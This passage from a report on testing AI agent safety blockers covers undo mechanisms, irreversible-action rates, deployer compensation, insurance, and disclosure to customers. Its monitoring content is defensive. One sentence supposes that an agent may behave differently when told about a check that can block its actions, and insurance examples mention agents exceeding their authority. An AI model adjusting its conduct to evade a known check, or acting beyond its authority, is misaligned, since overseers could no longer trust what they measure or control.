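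Two other methods avoided the loss. One checked for changes made after the agent's edit, found some, and left the file alone for a person to sort out. The other compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both edits had changed the same line, this method also left the file as it was.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row, which left the database looking just as it had before the agent touched it.

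The results for Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, were less obvious. In Git, a "commit" saves a new version, and a "soft reset" undoes the commit without changing the files. Waghmare and Sufi had labeled the commit tool R1 because of this undo, which worked in ordinary cases but failed when the agent's commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. Git keeps a record that a merge is in progress. The commit deletes that record, and the soft reset does not restore it, even though the files look right.

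Git's undo can also undo the wrong person's commit. The soft reset steps back by one commit, so if a colleague has committed since the agent did, it removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's work isn't lost, because the file stays on disk.

These experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi picked cases to test particular claims, ran them on made-up files, and never had two people writing at the same time. They also note that another procedure might handle the merge correctly, and that they have no evidence of less harm in real use. The practical lesson for a deployer is to test each undo on its own systems before relying on it, including a case where somebody has worked on the same thing in the meantime.

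### Saving the prior state before the action runs

Many actions are irreversible only because nobody kept a copy. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, built software for several agents that work on one live system, where it sometimes has to take back one agent's change so that another's can go first. Every tool in it has three parts:

1. **Prepare** runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need.
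2. **Exec** carries out the action.
3. **Reverse** is a script that restores the earlier state and can run at any time until the agent's session ends.

The prepare step has to come before the action. For example, deleting a whole database also deletes the information needed to rebuild it, so the prepare step first copies the database's structure and every row.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks of diagnosing and repairing faults in a group of servers. Another agent wrote the tools as they were needed, and all 12 tools that changed anything got a reverse script that could run. That is encouraging, but servers are a favorable case, since one of the changes was to the number of running copies of a program, which is easy to set back. Lyu and colleagues tag emails and payments as unrecoverable, and the software holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

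Saving the prior state would make more actions eligible in the shoe shop. For example, the agent could delete a branch that exists nowhere else, because the shop can copy it first. The shop has to keep the copy until it knows the result, which may take weeks. Lyu and colleagues delete their copies as soon as the agent's session is final.

The copy also has to exist before the action starts. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action classed as restorable only because of a saved copy returns to its original class if the save fails. They applied these rules to recorded runs of an agent on two benchmarks. Only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a private saved copy, and a simulation restored all 15 files exactly.

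Restoring a saved copy undoes changes only to what the copy contains. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for agents that operate ordinary apps. In *Task-State Governance*, they warn that saving a checkpoint of a task does not roll back the apps themselves. For example, if an agent's edit to a stock record triggers an automatic order to a supplier, restoring the record won't cancel the order.

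### Searching for an action that reverses the first

An order or a booking involves another organization, so the shop needs a second action that reverses the first. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for one in advance. A person first writes a table of which tools undo which others. When the agent proposes an action, the software works backward through the table to find a series of later actions that would reverse it, and scores the result from 0 to 1:

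- An exact inverse scores the table author's confidence in that entry, for example 0.9.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores the same, provided the condition holds at that moment. Otherwise it scores 0.
- A compensation loses a share for what it fails to recover. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10%, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

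The series gets the score of its least reversible step, and the gate blocks anything under 0.80. Using the lowest score makes sense because an average could pass a series with one irreversible step if its other steps were easy to reverse.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each model and business, with and without the gate. The gate raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four models that had done worst on their own gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two best scored lower than before. In retail, five of the six models did worse with the gate, including one whose score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

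The retail losses are a warning for shops. The tools the gate blocked most often in retail included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which the table counted as outside effects and scored 0. Customers often make legitimate requests for both. Kang and colleagues think this plausibly explains the losses, though they didn't label the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

Even the airline gains may not come from looking for an inverse. In a follow-up on one model, Kang and colleagues limited the table to exact inverses. The airline table has none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full table.

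They also never tested whether the inverse actions worked. A holdout would test this, since the shop would sometimes have to reverse an action. Until it has done so, a table like this is best used as a list of undo procedures to try on test accounts.

### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the traffic of customers who build on its models. The estimate amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample.

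This is consistent with Waghmare and Sufi's count of 115 irreversible tools out of 536, or 21%. They counted each tool once, while Anthropic counted each use, and agents probably read files far more often than they send emails.

The 0.8% figure is rough. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the data to check Claude's classifications. Claude judged each call separately, so it could have missed harmless-looking steps that together had a permanent result. Some of the actions may have been simulations. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version histories make many mistakes easy to reverse, and the sampling gives extra weight to long jobs with many small edits. An agent that runs a shop could easily have a higher share of irreversible actions.

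The share of irreversible actions should be higher still among flagged actions, because a blocker lets read-only actions through and checks for things like mass deletion and data leaving the company, which are often permanent. How much higher depends on how much more likely the blocker is to flag an irreversible action than a reversible one, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published. If 0.8% of all actions are irreversible and the blocker is 10 times as likely to flag them, they make up 7% of flagged actions. If it is 100 times as likely, they make up 45%.

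| How much likelier the blocker is to flag an irreversible action | Irreversible share of flagged actions |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.8% |
| 10 times | 7% |
| 100 times | 45% |

Most irreversible actions probably go ahead without being denied. At Anthropic's rate, 80 of every 10,000 actions are irreversible, while OpenAI's snapshot of its internal coding agents had 7 denials in 10,000. The figures come from different agents, so the comparison is rough, but even if all 7 denied actions were irreversible, more than 70 others would have gone ahead. Most irreversible actions are presumably things somebody wanted, like the email to a customer. A deployer therefore can't treat irreversible actions and flagged actions as the same group, and it can learn about irreversible actions from the many that its blocker already allows.

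### What a mistake costs when undo usually works

The shop's expected loss of $336 a month assumed that it never undid anything.

Now suppose that undo succeeds 90% of the time and that a successful undo still leaves 10% of the average $80 loss, or $8, in fees and staff time. The expected loss from one harmful action is

0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $80 = $7.20 + $8.00 = $15.20.

An average month has 4.2 harmful actions (30% of 14), so that comes to about $64 a month. In general, if a harmful action costs *L*, undo succeeds with probability *s*, and a successful undo still leaves a fraction *r* of the loss, the expected residual loss is *L* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *r*].

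Reversing actions cuts the expected loss by about four fifths, to $64 a month. Almost half of that comes from reversals that worked, so a shop that counted only failed reversals would expect to lose just $34. The proposal requires the deployer to pay the remaining loss too.

The calculation assumes that the shop notices every harmful action in time. If it notices only 60% of them, undo succeeds for 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, and the expected loss rises to about $173 a month. Making undo work every time would cut that loss to $155, while noticing 80% of harmful actions would cut it to $118, so the shop would do better to spend its money on noticing mistakes.

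The 90% also has to be the success rate for undoing harmful actions. An honest customer who gets a refund by mistake will usually accept a new charge, while a thief will have canceled the card. If the shop measures its success rate on test orders or honest mistakes, it will overestimate how often it can recover money from thieves.

Being able to undo actions doesn't reduce the worst-case loss, because every reversal in a month could fail together, for example if the payment company is refusing charges. The stopping rule should therefore set aside $200 for each open action until the shop has confirmed the undo, then replace the $200 with the actual leftover cost. Undo also helps little with the larger danger from the previous section, that the eligibility check admits an action it should have excluded, since many of those actions are excluded because nobody can reverse them.

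### How long to leave an action in place

Every undo has a time limit, called the undo window. It closes when the deployer deletes the saved copy, when a supplier stops accepting cancellations, or when an outsider does something that can't be taken back. Sometimes it closes almost at once. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, the tool made its change final before it reported back to the agent, so the database's own command for canceling changes could no longer cancel it. Using values saved beforehand, the change could be undone for longer.

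The shop could limit its losses by undoing a doubtful action immediately, but it has to leave the action alone to learn whether it was harmful. If it charged every refund it let through back to the customer on the first day, it would recover nearly all the money but learn nothing about which customers would have returned their shoes. It would also take money from honest people whose parcels were in the mail.

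Suppose instead that the shop picks one day to check each refund and charges the card again if the refund looks like a loss. Customers have 30 days to return their shoes. The figures here are invented, but they follow the expected pattern, in which harm becomes easier to see over time and attempts to undo the refund become less likely to work.

| Day of the check | Harmful refunds the shop can recognize | New charges that still go through | Harmful refunds recovered |
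|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| 14 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 30 | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| 60 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The shop recovers the most by checking on day 30. It would learn slightly more by waiting until day 60, when the last late parcels have arrived, but by then it could recover far less. Learning and recovery conflict only mildly here, because most of the information arrives while undo still works fairly well.

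The results of other actions become known only after it is too late to undo them. The shop may not learn for three months that the $150 order of shoe boxes was unnecessary, but the supplier accepts returns for only two weeks. The shop could ask its buyer on day 13 whether the order looks sensible, but that would give it an expert's opinion instead of an observed result, and it can get such opinions without letting the action through. An action should therefore be eligible only if its result normally becomes known before the undo window closes.

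Waiting also makes an action harder to undo. The longer a changed file or stock record stays in place, the more other people may build on it, and the shop then has to separate their work from the agent's. A change that the shop could have reversed exactly in the first hour may, by the end of the week, need a compensating action that takes much more work.

Undoing an action as soon as harm appears can make the measured loss too low. If the shop corrects the $12 price after one sale, it records a loss of $108. Without the blocker or the holdout, nobody would have been watching that edit, and the price might have stayed up for 40 sales and cost $4,320. The shop should record the $108 as a minimum, along with how long its ordinary checks usually take to catch a wrong price. It can use that time to estimate the full loss, or rerun the edit on a saved copy of its system, where no customer can buy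 anything.

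## Making the deployer pay for the losses

A let-through action may still cost someone money after the shop undoes what it can. If the shop refunds $40 to a customer who keeps the shoes, the shop already bears the loss. But suppose the agent charges a customer twice for one $120 pair of shoes. The blocker flags the second charge, the draw lets it through, and the customer's bank adds a $35 overdraft fee, which refunding the $120 doesn't cover.

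The payment requirement obliges the deployer to compensate anyone harmed by a let-through action, so that they end up where they would have been if the action had been blocked. The shop owes this customer $155, all of which counts toward the $200 cap. The shop owes the money even if the eligibility check worked as designed, because the shop gets the data.

### The duty to compensate people in drug trials

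Drug trials also expose some people to risk so that others can learn. Article 76 of the EU's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation requires every member state to have a system that compensates participants for any damage they suffer from taking part. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent, and it must suit the nature and extent of the risk. The sponsor and the investigator must use it. Low-intervention trials, which add little risk to normal treatment, need no extra cover if existing arrangements cover any possible damage.

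As in clinical trials, a deployer running a holdout could arrange compensation before anyone gets hurt and scale it to the risk, so that a shop risking $200 at a time doesn't need a hospital's insurance. Harm is harder to detect in a holdout, though, because trial participants know they are in a trial and doctors monitor them, whereas a customer may never look at the card statement.

### Reserve, insurance and guarantee

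A reserve is money the deployer sets aside. The shop could put its $5,000 quarterly loss budget into a separate account before the quarter starts. This would cover every loss the holdout allows by design, and the shop could pay a customer the same day. If the shop might go bankrupt, a trust account would be safer, because other creditors could otherwise claim the money.

Insurance is a poor way to pay for losses this small. A policy with a $10,000 deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays) would not cover a $155 mistake. The policy would help if the eligibility check wrongly admitted an action that loses $50,000, which is ten times the quarterly budget. It is therefore sensible for the deployer to pay for the planned losses from a reserve and to insure against that kind of accident.

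A guarantee is the deployer's promise to pay users. It gives them a right to the money but doesn't fund the payment, so the deployer still needs a reserve or an insurer. Insurers may not cover these payments. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers* warns that the professional liability policies technology companies buy typically exclude liability a company takes on by promising to indemnify its customers. Armilla has an interest in pointing this out because it sells an alternative, but a deployer should still check its policy before offering a guarantee.

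Some fraud-screening companies sell online shops a guarantee against chargebacks, which are card payments that the customer's bank takes back from the shop. If the company approves an order that turns out to be fraudulent, it repays the shop, as a deployer would pay for its mistakes in a holdout. But if the company owes nothing for the good orders it turns away, it has a reason to refuse too many. Similarly, a deployer that pays for harm from the actions it lets through, but not for false blocks, has a reason to keep blocking and run no holdout.

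### American Express's promise to cardholders

Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which American Express announced in April 2026, is the closest thing to a published guarantee for agent mistakes. The table compares its brief terms, as given in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, with what a holdout would need.

| | Agent Purchase Protection | A holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Holders of the company's US credit cards who use an agent registered with it | Anyone whom a let-through action harms |
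| What counts as a mistake | The purchase departs from instructions that the customer approved and the agent passed on to American Express | Any loss that the block would have prevented |
| What the customer gets | The full charge, plus other reasonable charges that follow directly from the error | The full loss |
| What has to happen first | The customer starts a return with the merchant, where possible | The deployer undoes the action itself |
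| Possible refusals | Subjective or unverifiable instructions, such as "best" or "really nice", and fraudulent claims | Fraudulent claims |
| How payment starts | The customer claims and American Express reviews the claim | The deployer pays when it finds the harm, or on a claim |

These terms clearly cover a customer who asks for white Nike shoes in size 9 and gets Adidas. They are too narrow for a holdout, because an action that was let through can follow the customer's instructions exactly and still do harm. A customer might tell the agent to reorder last year's boots without realizing that the size was wrong. If the blocker would have stopped the order, the holdout caused the loss.

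The definition also excludes an agent that an attacker has taken over. According to Mușat (2026), American Express would treat the resulting purchase as fraud, which has its own dispute process. In a holdout, this distinction shouldn't affect the customer, because the shop let the action through in either case.

A card company can reasonably require the customer to try a return first, because it didn't make the mistake and can't take the goods back. In a holdout, the deployer caused the problem and has already worked out how to reverse it, so it should do the reversal itself instead of leaving that work to the customer.

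The shop would do better to exclude subjective requests from the draw. If someone asks for "the best" running shoes under $150, nobody can prove that the agent chose wrongly. Refusing compensation for lack of proof would leave customers with real losses, and the shop would probably record the actions that caused them as harmless.

Six months after the announcement, the protection still did not seem to be in use. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that American Express published its method for recording a customer's instructions on October 13 but still said the full terms would come later. The company also said that nobody had yet connected the method to a live service. Since the protection depends on receiving those instructions, there can hardly be any claims yet to show what such a promise costs.

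### What AI agent insurance covers

Insurers have begun to sell policies written for agents. Cowbell, a US insurer of smaller businesses, will offer one from January 1, 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without required approval or failing to operate within established controls (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy may cover both the business's own losses and claims from other people. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of the company's examples, in which an agent misreads approval records and pays some supplier invoices twice. One supplier then goes into liquidation, and the business can't recover all its money.

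Larger businesses can buy cover with higher limits, far above what a small holdout needs. Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million, with cover for claims over agents' wrong decisions and improper use of tools. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and that few insurers sell such cover.

The gaps in these policies matter more to a deployer. Insurers have been removing AI from ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. Some specialist AI policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, so a shop that moves its agent to a newer model could lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box"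 systems that the business can't explain, which could include almost any agent built on a language model.

Even where a policy applies, insurers may argue over who pays. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the likely dispute, in which the business blames the agent's developer and the developer says the business set it up wrongly. The shop should pay the customer from its reserve first and pursue the insurer or the developer afterwards, so that the customer doesn't have to wait for the result.

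### Would a policy cover a loss the deployer knowingly allowed?

A let-through action might not count as an incident under Cowbell's policy. The second $120 charge went out because the shop's own software randomly selected it for approval, so the agent had approval and the controls worked as designed. The shop could reply that Cowbell's definition of an incident also includes "inaccurate or unsafe outputs", and that a double charge is inaccurate. The outcome would depend on the policy's exact wording.

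A separate problem is that insurance law generally doesn't let people insure harm they cause on purpose. Section 533 of California's insurance code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*, releases insurers from paying for losses the insured causes willfully, but not for losses caused by negligence. The California Supreme Court's *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K* (1991) confirms that this rule is part of every insurance policy and doesn't bar cover for negligent or reckless acts.

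A holdout is neither clearly willful nor clearly negligent. The shop lets the charge through on purpose, but it doesn't want the customer to lose money and thinks there is a 70% chance that no harm will follow. That looks more like a calculated risk than willful harm, so the rule itself probably wouldn't bar cover, but the policy's own terms might. The policy in the 1991 case also excluded injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". An insurer relying on such an exclusion would certainly quote the shop's written plan, which predicts that 30% of let-through actions will do harm at an average cost of $80.

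An allegation of willful conduct can also bar insurance coverage for related claims in the same lawsuit. Hasan's *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage Under California Insurance Code* reports a 2023 federal ruling that a claim of intentional interference with contracts was uninsurable. The court also denied coverage for related claims that didn't necessarily involve willful acts, because it couldn't separate them from the willful one. If a customer sued the shop both for deliberately overcharging people as an experiment and for carelessness, the insurer might refuse to pay for either.

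The shop has a stronger case for cover in the $50,000 accident, because it wrote a rule to keep the action out of the draw and the rule failed. That is much closer to ordinary negligence. Even so, the shop should describe the holdout to the insurer before buying the policy and get the insurer's agreement in writing, because an insurer that learns of the holdout from the first claim will look for a reason not to pay.

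### Automatic payment and payment on a claim

The shop can pay people when it finds that an action harmed them, or wait for them to ask. Suppose charges let through during a long holdout cost 100 customers $20 each. Half of them notice, and 80% of those who notice file a claim. If the shop waits for claims, it pays 40 customers, and the other 60 lose $1,200 in total.

Now suppose the shop checks every let-through charge against its own order records and catches 90 of the 100 errors. It pays those customers without being asked, and the remaining ten lose $200 in total. If the shop also accepts claims, about four of the ten might file one, leaving six who lose $120 in total. More than six could go uncompensated, because an error that is hard to spot in the shop's records may also be hard to spot on a card statement.

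Automatic payment is unusually practical in a holdout. A company that promises to pay for every mistake its agent makes has to find those mistakes among millions of actions. The shop has only 14 actions a month to check, which a person could do in an afternoon, and it has to find out what each one did anyway to get any measurement from the holdout. The shop should therefore pay automatically and keep claims as a backup.

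When neither the shop nor the customer notices an error, the customer bears the loss. The shop could pay a small sum to every customer whose account is affected by an action it let through. If 30% of these actions do harm, at an average of $80, and the shop misses one in ten of the harmful ones, the missed losses average 0.3 × 0.1 × $80 = $2.40 per action. Paying each customer $2.40 would be a fair way for the shop to give up what it saves by missing errors. It would return the missed money to customers as a group, but a customer who lost $120 would still be $117.60 short.

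### Does paying keep the caps low?

Making the deployer pay is fair, and it is also supposed to make the deployer careful. Suppose the shop considers raising its dollar cap from $200 to $1,000, which would make 20 more flagged actions eligible each month. If each has a 5% chance of being let through, one more would run each month on average. If 30% of these larger actions do harm, at an average cost of $600, the change adds 0.3 × $600 = $180 a month in expected losses. If the shop has to cover those losses, it gains from raising the cap only when the extra information is worth more than $180 a month to it, whereas if customers bear them, it gains even when the information is worth only $10.

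This works only if the shop actually pays for the harm. If customers must file claims and only 40% of those harmed do, the shop expects to pay $72 of the $180, so it would set the cap too high. It would also save money by making claims harder to file. Paying two and a half times each claimed loss would bring the expected cost back to $180 but would also make false claims more profitable. Paying customers automatically solves the problem more directly.

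Insurance also weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays for losses above the deductible. Insurers try to restore it through the premium. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that tests agents and arranges cover for them, sets prices that reflect how safe the agent is, according to Fortune (2025). Cowbell's underwriters consider how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority the agents have and what controls apply. But if the premium is set once a year and the shop raises its cap in March, it may pay nothing extra until the policy renews.

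Money can't repair some losses. The severity limit bars the worst of these, such as leaked addresses and injuries, but others will still occur. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels an order for $120 shoes that a customer needed for a wedding on Saturday. The shop can refund the $120 and add a voucher, but the customer still won't have the shoes. The shop would lose little money, so it would have little financial incentive to avoid such actions. A deployer's willingness to pay is therefore not a reason to relax the severity limit.

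A guarantee in the shop's terms of sale covers only its customers. Suppose the agent gets one digit wrong when updating the phone number on the returns page, and a stranger gets the shop's calls for a week. That person has no account to credit and may not know whom to complain to. Article 76 of the European clinical trials law similarly covers only participants, though a proposed amendment would extend it to third parties and the environment. GDV, the German insurers' association, opposes the extension and wants clearer terms if lawmakers adopt it anyway. The shop could open its claims process to everyone, but it is safer not to let through flagged actions that could harm people it can't identify.

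People may check an agent's work less if they know somebody will pay for its mistakes. This is a serious concern for American Express's promise, which covers every purchase. A promise to cover losses from a holdout should discourage checking less, because the holdout lets through only 14 of the agent's 1,000,000 actions a month and customers can't predict which ones.

False claims are also easier to control in a holdout, because the shop can check each claim against its list of the actions it let through and reject any that doesn't match. Someone could still try to get onto the list by repeatedly asking for doubtful refunds, which is another reason for a per-user cap.

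Evidence from card payments is mixed. Mușat cites a forecast by Mastercard and Ethoca that disputes worldwide will grow from nearly 261 million in 2025 to 324 million in 2028, partly because of refund abuse. American Express has seen no rise in disputes from agent purchases, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). But there have been few such purchases.

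A charge of $180 a month may not deter a large company, because it gains more than a small one from the same information. Its wealth isn't really the reason, since a rich company that wants to maximize profit still prefers not to waste $180. Suppose the extra results from the higher cap are worth $100 a month to one shop. The shop wouldn't spend $180 to get them. A company that runs agents for 1,000 similar shops could use those results in all of them and gain $100,000 a month, so it would pay $180, or even $18,000.

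A company may also have other reasons to pay. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, Kubinec (2026) asked American Express executive Luke Gebb what covering agent errors would cost. Gebb answered that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring the company more transactions. That is a sound business reason, but it means that a company can accept many errors in order to grow. Payment alone won't keep a large deployer's caps low. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the data should set them, such as an independent risk officer or, as with ASIC's sandbox, a regulator.

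### How a claims process distorts the measured harm

A shop that pays only on claims may mismeasure harm if it uses those claims as its record. Suppose it lets through 100 charges, and 30 of them cost the customer $80 each, for a total of $2,400. If 40% of the harmed customers claim, the shop receives 12 valid claims. If 10% of the 70 unharmed customers also claim $80, it receives 7 false ones. The shop pays all 19 and records $1,520 in losses.

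| | True figure | Figure from claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of charges that did harm | 30% | 19% |
| Total loss | $2,400 | $1,520 |

The false claims happen to make up for some of the missing honest ones. The shop would underestimate the harm further if it received fewer honest claims, and would overestimate it if it received enough false ones. The shop can't tell from the claims alone whether its estimate is too low or too high. If it used these figures to judge its blocker, it would conclude that 81% of the blocks on such charges were mistaken, when the true share is 70%.

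The rules for paying claims also introduce errors into the measurement. If customers have to try a return first, those who get their money back that way never file a claim, and the shop may count the action as harmless. If the shop refuses claims about vague requests, it records no loss for them either. Staff who have to keep payments down will tend to reject doubtful claims, and each rejection makes the agent look safer and the blocker less useful.

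The record can also understate harm if customers trust the shop to find its own mistakes and stop reading their statements. Fewer of them then file claims, so the measured harm falls while the real harm stays the same, or grows because errors last longer.

The shop should have one person investigate all 14 let-through actions each month, whether or not anyone has complained, and record any losses before the shop pays compensation. A different person should decide what to pay. The double-charged customer's $155 loss then appears in the results even though the shop has repaid all of it.

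## What users and other affected people are told

The fourth limit on a holdout is disclosure, so the deployer has to tell people about it. A customer who doesn't know about the holdout can't opt out, and has less reason to look for a loss that the shop missed. But disclosure may change how customers act, and the shop would then not be measuring its normal business.

### Four levels of disclosure

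| What the shop does | What a customer can decide | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a line to its terms of service | Whether to use the shop at all, if they read the line | Almost none |
| Shows a plain notice with a way to opt out | Whether to stay in the draw | A few customers leave, some watch the agent more closely, and attackers can read the notice too |
| Asks each customer to opt in | Whether to enter the draw | The results come only from volunteers, who also know about the test |
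| Reports each let-through action afterwards | Whether to claim for a loss, and whether to stay in later draws | Little for that action if the shop has already recorded the result, but the customer may act differently from then on |

A report afterwards can't give the customer a choice about an action that has already run, so the shop should combine it with a notice or an opt-in.

If the shop reports a $40 refund on the first day, a dishonest customer learns that someone is checking whether the shoes come back, and may return them. The shop should therefore wait until it checks the refund on day 30. But it should report a double charge as soon as it finds the error in its own records, because each day's delay could cost the customer an overdraft fee.

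For most actions, a plain notice with an opt-out, followed by a report, seems best. The shop should ask for an opt-in when the customer could lose something money can't replace, such as shoes for a wedding on Saturday. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, as a dispute over a Facebook experiment shows.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, report that the experiment covered 689,003 people and that the emotions in the posts they saw affected their own. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones.

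Facebook did not tell these users beforehand or let them opt out. They found out when the study came out in June 2014, according to The Daily Dot. The paper defended this on the grounds that every user had accepted Facebook's data use policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent" (quoted in Research Live's *Emotion proves contagious on Facebook*). Many researchers and journalists disagreed. Their two main complaints, according to Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, were that users had consented only to the standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics of the study.

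The journal then published a statement of concern. Chow's *Journal responds after controversial Facebook emotion study* quotes the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, who wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US federal rules on research with people. But he added that its practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent".

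An editor's cautious statement leaves open whether general terms can ever count as consent, and a more useful test is whether users could have based a decision on them. Facebook pointed to a clause saying that it might use people's data for research. Users who read it would have learned that researchers might study their posts, but not that Facebook might change what they saw to study their reaction. They could refuse only by leaving Facebook. A shop whose terms say "we may test our automated systems" gives its customers no more choice than Facebook gave its users.

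A good objection to asking for more disclosure is that companies often change their software without telling anyone, and a shop with no blocker would let all 280 eligible actions run each month. It seems odd to demand a notice only from the shop that lets 14 through and checks what happens. If disclosure were very burdensome, some deployers would never test their blockers, which wouldn't help customers.

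However, the shop has a specific reason to think these 14 actions are risky, because its own blocker flagged them. Customers may also be relying on that blocker, especially if the shop advertises it. Telling them that the shop lets some flagged actions through takes only a few sentences.

### A sample notice and what it can leave out

The shop could show this notice when a customer first uses the agent, and keep it in the account settings:

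> Our shopping assistant has a safety check that stops actions it considers risky. To learn how often the check is wrong, we let fewer than one in ten of those actions, chosen at random, go ahead. We do this only when we expect to be able to undo the action and the loss can't exceed $200, and we repay any loss it causes you. You can opt out here at any time without affecting your orders, and we will tell you afterwards if we let one of your actions through.

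The notice leaves out the exact pass probability. A customer deciding whether to stay in needs to know that the share is small and how much is at stake, and hardly anyone would decide differently at 7% than at 5%. But "small" needs an upper limit, because otherwise the shop could raise the probability to 50% without changing the notice.

The shop can also wait until it sends the report to disclose when it made each draw and which actions it let through. If it announced that it had just let a charge through, the customer would check that charge unusually carefully. The shop can give the exact probability and the log of draws to someone outside the team that runs the holdout, so that this person can check what the shop is withholding.

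The shop must disclose that its safety check would have stopped these actions. A statement such as "We're always testing ways to improve your experience" would be true, but it would hide the experiment. But the shop should keep the notice out of the agent's instructions, because an agent may behave differently when told about a check that can block its actions.

### How volunteers differ from other customers

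Suppose 84 of the 280 eligible actions, or 30%, would do harm. The shop asks customers to opt in, and those who agree account for 28 of the actions. Most of these customers are loyal and return their shoes, so only 4 of the 28 actions would do harm. On average, the shop would measure a harm rate of 14%, less than half the true rate. It would conclude that 86% of its blocks on eligible actions were false, when the true figure is 70%.

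Running the holdout for longer wouldn't correct this, because the extra results would come from the same volunteers. The shop also can't assume that the error always makes the agent look safe, because customers who hope to profit from mistaken refunds have a reason to volunteer too.

An opt-out distorts the result much less. Suppose the customers who opt out account for 14 of the 280 actions, or 5%. The table shows how much their absence could change the result, depending on how many of their actions would have done harm.

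| Harmful actions among the 14 that leave | Harm rate among the 266 that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 84 of 266, or 31.6% |
| All 14 | 70 of 266, or 26.3% |

Even in the worst case, an opt-out would keep the measured rate within four percentage points of the true 30%, apart from chance variation. With an opt-in, the 28 volunteered actions could have any harm rate from 0% to 100%. The default therefore greatly affects the measurement. It also affects customers, because under an opt-out, someone who ignores the notice stays in the draw without having agreed to it.

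A shop that has to use an opt-in can look for signs of bias by comparing how often volunteers and other customers have returned goods and disputed charges, which it already has on record. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because volunteers could differ in ways the shop's records don't show.

### Customers who watch more closely

The double-charged customer lost $155, including the $35 overdraft fee. A customer who has read the notice may check the card statement the same evening, call the shop and avoid the fee. The shop then records a loss of $120.

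Random selection doesn't remove this effect, because all the customers in the draw have seen the notice. The result is correct for customers who know about the holdout, but it becomes misleading if the shop ends the holdout, takes down the notice and assumes that customers will keep catching errors just as fast.

The shop can estimate the notice's effect from ordinary mistakes that the blocker never flagged. If the average time customers took to report those mistakes fell from 12 days to 5 after the notice, the notice has probably lowered the measured harm. This matters less if the shop plans to keep the notice permanently, although people may stop paying attention to it after a few months.

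The same comparison would show whether the promise of repayment has instead made customers less careful, since they would take longer to report mistakes.

### Attackers who read the notice

Thieves can also learn from the notice that some flagged refunds go out. Suppose a thief opens 100 accounts and requests a doubtful $200 refund on each, and the blocker flags all of them. Without a holdout the thief gets nothing, but with a 5% pass probability the thief gets five refunds on average, or $1,000. The $300 cap per user doesn't prevent this, because each account receives at most one $200 refund.

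The attack also distorts the measurement. If all 100 requests count as eligible, 184 of 380 eligible actions would do harm, and the measured rate would rise from 30% to about 48%. The shop would credit its blocker with stopping fraud that the holdout had attracted.

Keeping the pass probability secret helps only a little, since somebody with 100 accounts can estimate it by counting how many refunds arrive. A better defense is to admit to the draw only customers with, say, a year of normal purchases, which makes each fake account slow and expensive to prepare. But the shop then learns nothing about new customers, who may be the riskiest. The shop should also pause the draw if flagged refunds jump soon after the notice appears.

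### European rules on real-world testing

The closest rules in the European Union are Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act, which cover tests of high-risk AI systems on real people outside an official sandbox. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text with this July's amendments. Article 60 sets these conditions, among others:

- The national market surveillance authority approves a written test plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval.
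- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- The people in the test give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- The company running the test is liable for damage under the usual liability laws.

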